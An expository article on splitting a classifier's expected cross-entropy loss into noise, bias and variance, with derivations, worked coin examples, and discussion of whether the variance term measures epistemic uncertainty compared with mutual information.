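# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with the bias-variance decomposition of the cross-entropy loss

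## Background: predicted probabilities, cross-entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of labels. The bias-variance decomposition of the cross-entropy loss splits a classifier's expected loss into the randomness of the labels (noise), the systematic error of the typical trained model (bias) and the scatter among the models that the same training procedure could have produced (variance). A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random or because the model has not learned enough about it. The decomposition is appealing because noise seems to measure the first kind of uncertainty and variance the second. The decomposition is an exact identity, but whether its terms really measure these two kinds of uncertainty is a separate and harder question.

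### Predicted probabilities and the cross-entropy loss

For each input, most modern classifiers compute one score per label. These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into a list of probabilities, the model's prediction q, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two labels, logits of 2.2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and finite logits never give a probability of exactly zero.

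Each input also has a true label distribution, p, which gives the actual probability of each label for that input. If 70% of patients with exactly the same recorded symptoms have influenza, then p gives influenza a probability of 0.7, whatever any model predicts. Nobody observes p directly. A data set usually has a single label for each input, drawn at random from p.

The cross-entropy loss on one example is −ln q(y), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label y that occurred. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that gives influenza a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats if the patient has it and 2.30 nats if not. Averaging over labels drawn from p gives the cross-entropy between p and q. Two other quantities have the same form:

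- cross-entropy: −Σ p(y) ln q(y)
- entropy: H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)
- KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler): KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

Writing ln q(y) as ln p(y) − ln [p(y) / q(y)] connects them in one line:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p || q).

The entropy is the average loss of a perfect prediction, q = p. The KL divergence is the extra loss for predicting q when p is true, and it is zero only if the two are equal. In the influenza example the entropy is 0.61 nats, the model's expected loss is 0.76, and the KL divergence makes up the remaining 0.15. The KL divergence depends on the order of p and q, and swapping them here gives 0.12.

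Since the KL divergence is never negative, no prediction has a lower expected loss than the truth. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper score, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Sebastian Gruber, 2025) derives measures of both kinds of uncertainty from such scores. But an observed loss gives only the sum of the two parts. For example, a perfect model averages 0.61 nats on the influenza patients, and a poor model gets the same loss when it gives a probability of 0.54 to a label that is certain.

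### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains, however much is learned, because the label is random given the input. For a coin known to be fair, the right prediction is a probability of one half for heads. Its expected loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and watching a million more tosses would not lower it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true label probabilities, and more data or a better model can in principle reduce it. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed yet, one half may still be the most sensible prediction, but it reflects ignorance, and a few hundred tosses would lead to a better one. Gruber quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge."

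"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a widely used survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also borrow an example from weather forecasting to show that the two kinds of uncertainty can vary independently. A forecaster can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is unreliable.

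The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features the input includes. Cornelia Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) use the example of a fair die in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. With no measurements of the throw, the uncertainty about the result is purely aleatoric. If someone could record the die's starting position and every rotation, the result would follow from physics and no aleatoric uncertainty would be left. Similarly, adding a laboratory test to the influenza patients' recorded symptoms changes p itself. So aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of features. Given those features, anyone who knew p exactly for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several labels remained possible (*JUCAL*, 2026).

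Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect. The paper gives a simple counterexample to the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever disappears with more training data. Suppose that every training input has x = 0 and that the labels there are fair coin flips. At x = 1 the label always equals a hidden bit that has no effect at x = 0. More data at x = 0 would give no information about the label at x = 1, but a single label observed at x = 1 would reveal the bit. The uncertainty at x = 1 can hardly be aleatoric, because the bit fully determines the label. The phrase "in principle" in the definition above therefore has to cover data at inputs that are missing from the training set.

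### Why a trained model is random

Once training ends, a network's weights are fixed, and it gives the same prediction every time it sees the same input, unless its users add randomness. But those weights depend partly on chance. The training set is one of many samples that the same source could have supplied. The training program also makes random choices, typically the initial weights and the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called the seed. A different sample or seed would have produced a different network, and so a different q for the same input. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, therefore treat the trained model as a random variable with two sources of randomness, the data and the training procedure. They point out that randomness from the procedure can persist even with unlimited data.

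The effect of the seed can be large. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large five times on each of a range of tasks, changing only the seed, and measured how often two of the resulting models gave the same answer. Pairs agreed on 98% of inputs on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, but on only 72% on the SuperGLUE version of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 68% on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. Accuracy on RTE and COPA also varied a good deal between runs, so some of the disagreement may come from runs that went badly. This is less of a concern on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy stayed close to 85% for every seed and two models still gave different answers to about one question in twenty.

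A stable average, including the average loss, can therefore hide unstable predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of a language model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across five runs with different initial weights and data orders. This small spread doesn't show how much the runs differ on individual words, because the loss is averaged over a great many of them.

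*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the average KL divergence between the next-word predictions of two runs, using small language models of 14 to 410 million parameters with five seeds per size. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the runs' predictions diverged sharply even though each run's cross-entropy kept falling, which means each model was getting closer to the true distribution. The larger models' predictions later became more similar again, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

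### The squared-error decomposition

Statisticians used the bias-variance decomposition to account for this scatter long before anyone applied it to the cross-entropy. The standard reference in machine learning is *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992), which applies the decomposition to neural networks and notes that researchers in estimation theory had already studied the trade-off at length. The paper uses the squared error as its loss. For a label y that is either 0 or 1, the prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is the probability p that y = 1, so the result already covers a classifier with two labels.

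Let f be the model's predicted probability for a fixed input, and let E denote the average over the new label and the training sets that could have produced f. The derivation has two steps, each of which adds and subtracts the same quantity.

We can write y − f as (y − p) + (p − f) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because y − p has mean zero and the new label is independent of the training set. The average squared error is therefore the variance of the label, p(1 − p), plus the average of (f − p)². Geman and colleagues stress that the label's variance does not depend on the data or the estimator.

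Then write f − p as (f − E[f]) + (E[f] − p), where E[f] is the average prediction over training sets. The cross term vanishes again, because f − E[f] has mean zero. The result is

E[(y − f)²] = p(1 − p) + (E[f] − p)² + E[(f − E[f])²],

that is, noise plus squared bias plus variance.

Gruber works through the example of a coin that lands heads with probability p, where the prediction is the fraction of heads in n earlier tosses. This rule has no bias, its variance is p(1 − p)/n, and the noise is p(1 − p). As n grows, the variance shrinks towards zero and the noise stays the same, as epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty respectively should. The table below compares this rule with two others, for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and a training set of ten tosses. The second rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before taking the fraction. The third ignores the tosses and always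 predicts one half.

| Prediction rule | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of heads | 0.160 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.176 |
| Fraction after adding one head and one tail | 0.160 | 0.0025 | 0.011 | 0.174 |
| Always one half | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.250 |

The second rule adds a little bias but reduces variance by more, so its total error is slightly lower. This tradeoff is the dilemma in the title of the 1992 paper. A method flexible enough to fit anything is sensitive to the accidents of its training set, and making it less sensitive means biasing it towards some answer in advance. The third rule has zero variance even though it learns nothing about the coin.

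Gruber and colleagues explicitly match noise to aleatoric uncertainty, and variance and bias to two parts of epistemic uncertainty. Variance corresponds to error in estimating the model from limited data, and bias corresponds to error from having the wrong sort of model.

The 1992 decomposition needs two changes to apply to modern classifiers. First, it averages only over training sets, and for a neural network it should average over random seeds as well. Second, the loss is now the cross-entropy, which also splits exactly into three parts, with entropy replacing the label's variance and KL divergences replacing the squared differences.

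### Retraining instead of a posterior

Work on epistemic uncertainty more commonly starts from Bayesian statistics, which we have not used so far. A Bayesian modeller begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models that expresses what is plausible before seeing any data, and uses the one available training set to update it into a posterior. The spread of the posterior represents what is still unknown. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives the standard formula for the "epistemic" part as the entropy of the posterior's average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions.

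The bias-variance approach measures how much models would vary if the training procedure were run again with a fresh training set, a fresh seed or both, so it needs neither a prior nor a posterior. Suppose that ten tosses of the bent coin gave seven heads. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior, treating every bias as equally plausible, now has a posterior with a mean of 0.67 (the add-one-head-and-one-tail rule from the table) and a standard deviation of 0.13. A Bayesian whose prior was worth a hundred evenly split tosses gets a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.05 from the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Retraining corresponds to tossing the coin in new batches of ten and measuring how much the fraction of heads varies between batches. If the coin's true bias is 0.7, the standard deviation of that fraction is 0.14.

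The figure of 0.14 depends on the coin's true bias, which is unknown, so estimating it requires tossing many new batches or finding a substitute for them. The Bayesian calculation needs only the ten tosses already made. For a neural network, the equivalent of tossing new batches is collecting new training sets and training on each.

The two kinds of spread are easy to confuse because the same formulas apply to both. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), for example, defines epistemic uncertainty as a variance over a distribution of models, which can be either a Bayesian posterior or the sampling distribution of an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. The choice changes what the variance means. A posterior describes which models remain plausible given this training set and this prior, while a retraining distribution describes how much the training procedure's output depends on the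 random sampling of the data and the random seed.

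## How the cross-entropy loss splits into noise, bias and variance

Fix an input, and let E denote the average over the predictions q that retraining with fresh data and a fresh seed could produce. The expected cross-entropy loss then splits exactly:

E[cross-entropy] = H(p) + KL(p || c) + E[KL(c || q)].

The noise term is H(p), the entropy of the true label distribution p. The central prediction c is a particular kind of average of the models' predictions. The bias term, KL(p || c), is the extra loss from predicting c when p is true. The variance term, E[KL(c || q)], is the average KL divergence from c to the individual predictions q. Bias and variance add up to the excess loss, which a perfect model would not have.

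The formula has the same form as the squared-error decomposition, with c in place of the average prediction E[f]. But c is not the ordinary average of the predicted probabilities, and most of the difficulty is in finding the right average.

### The derivation

For one trained model the expected loss is H(p) + KL(p || q), as the background section showed. H(p) does not depend on the model, so averaging over models gives

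E[cross-entropy] = H(p) + E[KL(p || q)].

As with the squared error, the new label has to be independent of the trained model. This is true of a fresh test example but not of a training example, whose label has influenced the weights.

To split the excess loss E[KL(p || q)], take the average of ln q(y) over the models for each label y, and exponentiate it. The result is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the models give to y. These geometric means add up to less than one whenever the models disagree, so they need normalising. Call their sum Z:

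Z = Σ exp(E[ln q(y)]) and c(y) = exp(E[ln q(y)]) / Z.

Taking logarithms of the second equation gives E[ln q(y)] = ln c(y) + ln Z, which we can substitute into the excess loss:

E[KL(p || q)] = Σ p(y) (ln p(y) − E[ln q(y)])
= Σ p(y) (ln p(y) − ln c(y)) − ln Z
= KL(p || c) − ln Z.

The term ln Z comes out of the sum because it is the same for every label and the probabilities p(y) add up to one.

We still have to show that −ln Z is the variance term. The last calculation holds for any probability distribution p, so we can replace p with c. The left side becomes E[KL(c || q)], and the right side becomes KL(c || c) − ln Z, which equals −ln Z. The variance is therefore −ln Z, where Z is the normalising constant of c. It is zero only if every training run gives the same prediction, in which case Z = 1.

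The identity holds even if the models are inaccurate or the procedure could never produce the right model. The average can also be taken over a few trained models, but the terms then describe those models and only estimate the behaviour of the procedure. The one technical requirement is that every model gives every label a nonzero probability, because a single zero would make the geometric mean for that label zero. Softmax outputs with finite logits meet this requirement.

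### A worked example with two models

In a simple example, a label equals 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Training is equally likely to produce a model that gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 or one that gives it 0.5. With only two labels, the probability of label 1 specifies the whole distribution, so we can write the label's true distribution as p = 0.7.

The geometric mean of the two models' probabilities is √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for label 1 and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for label 0. Their sum is Z = 0.894, and dividing 0.671 by 0.894 gives c = 0.75.

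| Term | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, H(p) | −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 | 0.611 |
| Bias, KL(p \|\| c) | 0.7 ln(0.7/0.75) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) | 0.006 |
| Variance, E[KL(c \|\| q)] | average of 0.092 (for 0.9) and 0.131 (for 0.5) | 0.112 |
| Sum | | 0.729 |

The variance matches −ln 0.894 = 0.112. Averaging the two models' expected losses checks the total directly. The first model's expected loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765 nats. The second model's is ln 2 = 0.693 nats whatever the label, so the average is 0.729 nats.

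A forecaster who always predicted 0.75 would have an expected loss of 0.617, which is the noise plus the bias. So the variance is also the average reduction in loss from using the central prediction instead of a randomly chosen model. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (Gupta, Smith and colleagues, 2022) derives this interpretation by rearranging the terms of the decomposition.

### The same result in logits

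The variance also has a simple form in terms of the logits. Let z be the list of logits for one model, and let LSE(z), short for log-sum-exp, be ln Σ exp(z(y)). The softmax function then gives

ln q(y) = z(y) − LSE(z).

Averaging over models gives E[ln q(y)] = E[z(y)] − E[LSE(z)]. The last term is the same for every label, so it cancels in the normalisation, and c is simply the softmax of the average logits. Exponentiating and adding up over the labels gives ln Z = LSE(E[z]) − E[LSE(z)]. Since the variance is −ln Z,

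variance = E[LSE(z)] − LSE(E[z]).

Gruber and Buettner (2023) derived this form in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Earlier versions used log-probabilities, which required normalising each network's output first.

In the example, the first model's logits can be ln 9 and 0, and the second model's can both be 0. Their LSEs are ln 10 = 2.303 and ln 2 = 0.693, with an average of 1.498. The average logits are ln 3 and 0, and their LSE is ln 4 = 1.386. The difference is again 0.112.

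LSE is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so its average value is never below its value at the average input. The variance is the difference between these two values. Gruber and Buettner call it the Bregman information, a general name for E[φ(X)] − φ(E[X]) when φ is convex. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives the ordinary variance of a number. For LSE, adding a constant to all of one model's logits doesn't change the difference, because both terms change by the same amount.

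With two labels, only the difference d between the logits matters, and LSE reduces to ln(1 + e^d). A second-order approximation to the variance term is ½ c(1 − c) times the ordinary variance of d. In the example, d is either 2.197 or 0, so its variance is 1.207 and the approximation gives 0.113, very close to the exact value. The factor c(1 − c) shrinks as the central prediction becomes confident. If the two values of d were just as far apart but centred on 4, so that c = 0.98, the variance term would be only 0.012 nats.

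### Why the average runs over logits

The central prediction is 0.75 because the variance should depend only on the models, not on the true probability of the label. This choice leaves some bias, even though the ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.7, which equals the true probability and would make the bias zero.

To see what this demands, let m be any candidate for the central prediction. Subtracting KL(p || m) from the excess loss leaves

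E[KL(p || q)] − KL(p || m) = Σ p(y) (ln m(y) − E[ln q(y)]).

A decomposition around m would have to count this remainder as variance. The remainder is an average of the bracketed quantity, weighted by the true label probabilities p, so it is the same for every p only if the bracketed quantity is the same for every label. That makes m proportional to exp(E[ln q(y)]), so m has to be c.

With m = 0.7, the bracket is 0.043 for label 1 and 0.294 for label 0. For the same two models, the "variance" would therefore be 0.118 nats if p = 0.7 but 0.068 nats if p = 0.9. With c = 0.75 as the center instead, the bracket is 0.112 for both labels, so the variance doesn't depend on p.

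David Wolpert proposed a decomposition that used the ordinary average. Its terms add up to the loss, but Heskes (1998), in *Bias-variance decompositions for likelihood-based estimators*, objected to it because its variance term depends on the target.

Heskes claimed only that the new variance does not depend on the target *directly*. The formula for the variance term leaves out p, but p still affects the distribution of q, because training labels usually come from the same source as test labels. In the earlier coin example, a more random coin also gave more scattered predictions.

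### The order of the arguments

The KL divergence is asymmetric, so the order of the arguments in each term matters, and two special cases determine it. If every training run gives the same prediction q, then c = q and the variance is zero. The excess loss is then KL(p || q), so the bias must be KL(p || c) rather than KL(c || p). If c = p, the bias is zero and the whole excess loss, E[KL(p || q)], is variance, so the variance must be E[KL(c || q)].

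Reversing the arguments of the variance in the worked example changes it only from 0.112 to 0.108, but noise, bias and variance then no longer add up to the expected loss. The difference is much larger when models disagree confidently. If one model predicts 0.99 and the other 0.01, the central prediction is 0.5 and the variance is 1.61 nats, while the reversed quantity, E[KL(q || c)], is 0.64. At 0.999 and 0.001, the variance rises to 2.76, but the reversed quantity is still only 0.69 and can't exceed ln 2 for a symmetric pair. The variance is unbounded because the cross-entropy loss of a confident wrong prediction is unbounded.

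One could also reverse the loss and score each model by KL(q || p). Heskes points out that this loss splits in the same way, with the ordinary average of the probabilities as the central prediction. But calculating it requires knowing p, whereas the cross-entropy requires only the observed label.

### From the KL divergence to Bregman divergences

The decomposition in Heskes's 1998 note covers any loss that comes from a log-likelihood or a KL divergence. Heskes first defines the variance as the smallest average divergence, E[KL(a || q)], from any single distribution a to the models' predictions q. The central prediction is the a that achieves this minimum. It is the same c as in the derivation above, because replacing p with a there gives E[KL(a || q)] = KL(a || c) − ln Z, which is smallest when a = c.

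The squared-error decomposition is the special case in which each model predicts the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed spread. For class probabilities, *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) matches Heskes's terms one by one with those of a more general result for Bregman divergences.

A Bregman divergence is a measure of the difference between two points that comes from a strictly convex function F:

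D[x || y] = F(x) − F(y) − ⟨∇F(y), x − y⟩.

Here ∇F is the gradient (the slope in each direction) and the angle brackets denote an inner product. D[x || y] is the height of F at x above the tangent at y. For F(x) = x², D[x || y] is (x − y)², the squared error. For F(x) = Σ x(i) ln x(i), the negative entropy, it is the KL divergence between the probability distributions x and y.

*A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof that the expected value of any Bregman divergence splits into noise, bias and variance. Pfau first posted the note on his website in 2013, and researchers cited it widely in that form. In the 2025 version, he credits Hansen and Heskes (2000) with a decomposition for exponential families, and Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) with essentially the same theorem in work on proper scoring rules. He does not claim to have discovered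 the result.

The theorem covers the cross-entropy if we write an observed label as a distribution Y with a probability of one on the label that occurred. The entropy of such a distribution is zero, so D[Y || q] is just −ln q(y). With E now averaging over the label as well as over the models, Pfau's three terms are

- noise: E[D[Y || p]], which equals H(p)
- bias: D[p || c]
- variance: E[D[c || q]].

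The central prediction is again the point with the smallest average divergence to the models' predictions. In general, it satisfies ∇F(c) = E[∇F(q)], which Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, interpret as an ordinary mean in different coordinates. ∇F maps each prediction into these coordinates, which they call the dual space. The predictions are averaged there, and the inverse of ∇F maps the average back to give the dual mean. For the squared error, ∇F only doubles each number, so the dual mean equals the ordinary mean. For the KL divergence, ∇F takes logarithms, apart from a constant, and its inverse exponentiates and normalises, so the dual mean is the central prediction c.

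Moving from probabilities to logits, the dual space, also reverses the arguments of a Bregman divergence. This is easy to miss when reading the literature, especially since Gruber and Buettner also define the divergence with its arguments in the opposite order to Pfau. The bias term is still the same KL(p || c).

The dual mean also explains how combining several models into one prediction affects the bias and variance. Adlam and colleagues prove that averaging in the dual space, which for classifiers means averaging logits, reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging probabilities also reduces the variance under the cross-entropy, but it shifts the central prediction, so the bias can go up or down. The table below applies both methods to the worked example. Each combined prediction uses two independent training runs, which produce the same model half of the time.

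| Prediction | Central prediction | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.750 | 0.611 | 0.006 | 0.112 | 0.729 |
| Average of two models' logits | 0.750 | 0.611 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.673 |
| Average of two models' probabilities | 0.726 | 0.611 | 0.002 | 0.057 | 0.670 |

Averaging probabilities does slightly better here because it moves the central prediction towards the true value of 0.7. If p were 0.9, the same shift would increase the bias from 0.072 to 0.093 nats.

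### Losses that have no clean decomposition

Until recently, it was an open question whether other losses split in the same way. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) answers it for what it calls a clean decomposition. In a clean decomposition, the noise depends only on the labels, the variance depends only on the predictions, and the bias is the loss between one central label and one central prediction. The three terms must also add up to the expected loss for every distribution of labels and predictions.

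The theorem covers continuous, nonnegative losses that are zero only when the prediction matches the label. Among these, only Bregman divergences can have a clean decomposition, up to an invertible change of variables. Heskes also proves that the central prediction must be the unique point that minimises the variance, and that for an asymmetric loss no other order of the arguments works. The choices that looked peculiar for the cross-entropy are therefore necessary for a clean decomposition.

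The proof shifts two predictions slightly while keeping the central prediction fixed. The bias can't change, so the expected loss and the variance must change by the same amount for every possible label. This is only possible if the part of the loss that involves both the label and the prediction is a product of a function of the label and a function of the prediction, or a sum of such products. The cross-entropy, −Σ p(y) ln q(y), has this form.

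The condition is necessary but not always sufficient. The α-divergences, a family between the KL divergence and its reverse, are Bregman divergences after a change of variables. Heskes shows that they no longer decompose cleanly once the probabilities have to add up to one, although the KL divergence and its reverse still do.

The zero-one loss is the best-known loss for which bias and variance don't add up to the error. It is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Suppose that 70% of retrained models answer "yes" to a question and 30% answer "no". The central prediction is the majority answer, "yes", and the variance is 0.3, the share of models that depart from it. If "yes" is correct, the bias is 0 and the error rate is 0.3, which equals bias plus variance. If "no" is correct, the bias is 1 and bias plus variance is 1.3, but the error rate is only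 0.7 because the 30% that disagree with the majority are right. Disagreement among the models then lowers the error rate instead of adding to it. *Bias–variance analysis of SVMs*, a paper on support vector machines, traces this observation to Friedman (1997), who found that more variance can reduce the error when the prediction is biased.

Researchers had tried for years to work around the problem. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, judged that every earlier proposal for the zero-one loss had significant shortcomings and offered definitions for an arbitrary loss. Heskes's 1998 note treats the zero-one loss as a limiting case of a log-likelihood. In the "yes" and "no" example with "no" correct, Heskes's approach gives a variance of 0.3 and a remainder of 0.4, which add up to 0.7. But the remainder is the majority's share of the votes minus the correct answer's share,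 so it depends on how the models split as well as on their central prediction, and is no longer the error of a typical model. Under the 2025 theorem, every such repair makes the variance depend on the label, makes the bias depend on the scatter of the predictions, or leaves terms that don't add up.

The exact split therefore applies to a classifier's cross-entropy but not to its accuracy. Heskes also notes that Bregman divergences are sensitive to outliers, so restricting the split to them rules out losses designed to resist outliers.

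### When there is only one observed label

Some papers use a shorter version of the decomposition, with only a bias and a variance. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, state it for a single observed label y, which they treat as the whole truth about the input:

E[−ln q(y)] = −ln c(y) + E[KL(c || q)].

They call the first term on the right the bias. It is the KL divergence from a distribution that puts all its probability on y to the central prediction. The equation is correct, and its variance term is the same as before. But it has no noise term, because a distribution with all its probability on one label has zero entropy.

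The shorter formula includes the noise in the bias. In the worked example, −ln c(y) is 0.288 nats if the label is 1 and 1.386 nats if it is 0. Averaging these with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.617 nats, which is the noise of 0.611 plus the true bias of 0.006. Someone who read this average as the bias would report a value nearly a hundred times too large and might conclude that the training procedure was badly wrong, even though almost all of the figure comes from randomness in the labels.

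How much this matters depends on the data and on the question. If the input almost determines the label, the noise is small and the two versions are nearly the same. Yang and colleagues studied how bias and variance change as image classifiers become wider, with more units in each layer, and found that the bias falls steadily while the variance first rises and then falls. Noise in the test labels is the same for every model, so it raises the whole bias curve by a constant and doesn't affect the shape of either curve. Comparing the size of the bias with the size of the variance is less reliable, because the bias includes that constant.

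When Yang and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones, the variance increased because the networks depended on which labels happened to change. Randomness in the labels can therefore contribute to either term of the shorter formula, depending on whether it affects the test label or the training set.

A single label is not enough to separate noise from bias. Heskes makes the same point about the squared error. If the average model's prediction differs from the observed value, we cannot tell from the difference how much is noise and how much is bias. Separating the two requires p itself, or an estimate of it from repeated labels for the same input.

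## Reading the variance term as epistemic uncertainty

The variance term is not defined in terms of knowledge, so reading it as epistemic uncertainty needs an argument. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total uncertainty. By that standard, the variance should fall as learning goes on and be zero when nothing is left to learn.

### The case for the reading

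The variance depends only on the models' logits, so anyone with several trained models can compute it for an unlabelled input. This is useful in practice because people mostly want a measure of ignorance before they know the outcome. The noise and bias terms both contain p, so they can't be computed from the logits alone.

The variance is zero exactly when every training run gives the same prediction. If all runs have learned that a coin is fair, they have no variance, although the noise is 0.69 nats. When two runs disagree about an input, at least one of them must be wrong about the true label distribution p. Since the bias can't be negative, the average excess loss is at least as large as the variance, whatever p is. For example, if the variance is 0.112 nats, imperfect knowledge of p adds at least 0.112 nats to the average run's loss. But a small variance doesn't guarantee a small excess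 loss, because the runs can all make the same mistake.

Gruber and Buettner also use the variance to construct a confidence region. KL(c || q) is never negative and its average over training runs is the variance, so by Markov's inequality it is at least twenty times the variance in at most 5% of runs. If the variance is 0.005 nats and c = 0.7, at least 95% of runs predict a probability between about 0.48 and 0.87. The bound is loose, and the region surrounds the central prediction c, which may be far from p.

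### How the variance shrinks with data

To see how the variance depends on the amount of data, expand LSE around the average logits. The constant terms cancel and the linear term averages to zero, which leaves the quadratic term:

variance ≈ ½ tr(Σ ∇²LSE).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the logits across training runs, tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), and ∇²LSE is the Hessian of LSE (the matrix of second derivatives) at the average logits. The Hessian has c(i)(1 − c(i)) on the diagonal and −c(i)c(j) elsewhere. With two labels, the formula reduces to the earlier approximation, ½ c(1 − c) times the ordinary variance of the logit difference d.

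Now suppose that the model is simply the fraction f of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The variance of f is p(1 − p)/n. Near p, the logit difference d = ln [f / (1 − f)] changes 1/[p(1 − p)] times as fast as f, so its variance is about 1/[n p(1 − p)]. Since c is close to p,

variance term ≈ ½ p(1 − p) × 1/[n p(1 − p)] = 1/(2n).

This is 0.005 nats for 100 tosses and 0.0005 nats for 1,000. With K labels the same calculation gives (K − 1)/(2n).

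Because the probability p has cancelled out, the variance under the cross-entropy reflects only the sample size, at least approximately. This supports reading it as epistemic uncertainty. Under the squared error, the variance partly reflected the noise, because a more random coin gave more scattered predictions.

The approximation 1/(2n) ignores the small chance that all n tosses agree. The fraction is then 0 or 1, which makes the exact variance infinite. Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail keeps the variance finite. For p = 0.7, the exact variance with this rule is 0.037 nats for ten tosses, compared with 0.05 from the approximation, and just under 0.005 for 100.

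For a correctly specified model with k free parameters, maximum-likelihood fitting gives a variance of about k/(2n), averaged over inputs. This result doesn't carry over to neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples and can give different predictions when trained with different seeds, however much data there is. Jiménez and colleagues cite Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who found that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks can collapse as the networks get larger. A larger network trained on the same data has no additional evidence, so such a collapse is not a sign of learning.

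Variance can even go to zero at an input about which nothing has been learned. In Young's example, every training input has x = 0, and a hidden bit determines the label at x = 1. As data accumulates, a procedure that ignores x will predict closer and closer to one half at both inputs, so its variance at x = 1 goes to zero even though the bit remains completely unknown.

### Comparison with mutual information

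The usual Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the models' average entropy. It equals E[KL(q || q̄)], where q̄ is the ordinary average of the predictions. The variance term, E[KL(c || q)], has c as its centre instead of q̄, and the centre is the first argument of the KL divergence rather than the second.

In the worked example, q̄ is 0.7 and has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The models' predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 have entropies of 0.325 and 0.693 nats, which average 0.509. The mutual information is the difference between 0.611 and 0.509, or 0.102 nats, compared with a variance of 0.112 nats.

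Mutual information is the average extra loss from predicting q̄ when the truth is a randomly chosen model's prediction. This matches the Bayesian view of a posterior, in which the models are candidates for the truth. The variance is the average extra loss from predicting with a randomly chosen model when the truth is c, which suits retraining because the models are then estimates.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive mutual information from a loss of its own. They reverse the cross-entropy by drawing labels from the model's prediction and scoring them with the true distribution. The average then splits as

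−E[Σ q(y) ln p(y)] = KL(q̄ || p) + E[KL(q || q̄)] + E[H(q)].

The middle term is the mutual information, which plays the same role in the reversed loss as the variance term does in the ordinary loss. Alamri and colleagues call the reversed loss a subjective risk because it takes the outcomes from the model's own beliefs. The subjective risk is large when a model gives substantial probability to labels that almost never occur, and they suggest that it measures how realistic a model is, while the ordinary loss measures how correct it is. But the loss measured on a test set is the ordinary one, and the variance term is the only one of the two measures of disagreement that is a component of it.

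When the models differ only slightly, the choice between the measures hardly matters, because both have the same second-order approximation. For the coin, both are about 1/(2n). The table shows how the measures diverge as the difference between two models grows.

| Probabilities that two models give to label 1 | Variance term (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
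| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.112 | 0.102 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.000001 and 0.999999 | 6.2 | 0.69 |

Mutual information is the information that a label, drawn from a randomly chosen model, gives about which model it came from. With two models, it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however much their predictions differ. The variance has no upper bound. For two models that predict probabilities ε and 1 − ε, it is about ½ ln(1/ε) − ln 2 when ε is small. Alamri and colleagues describe both measures as guaranteed to be finite, but the variance can still be arbitrarily large.

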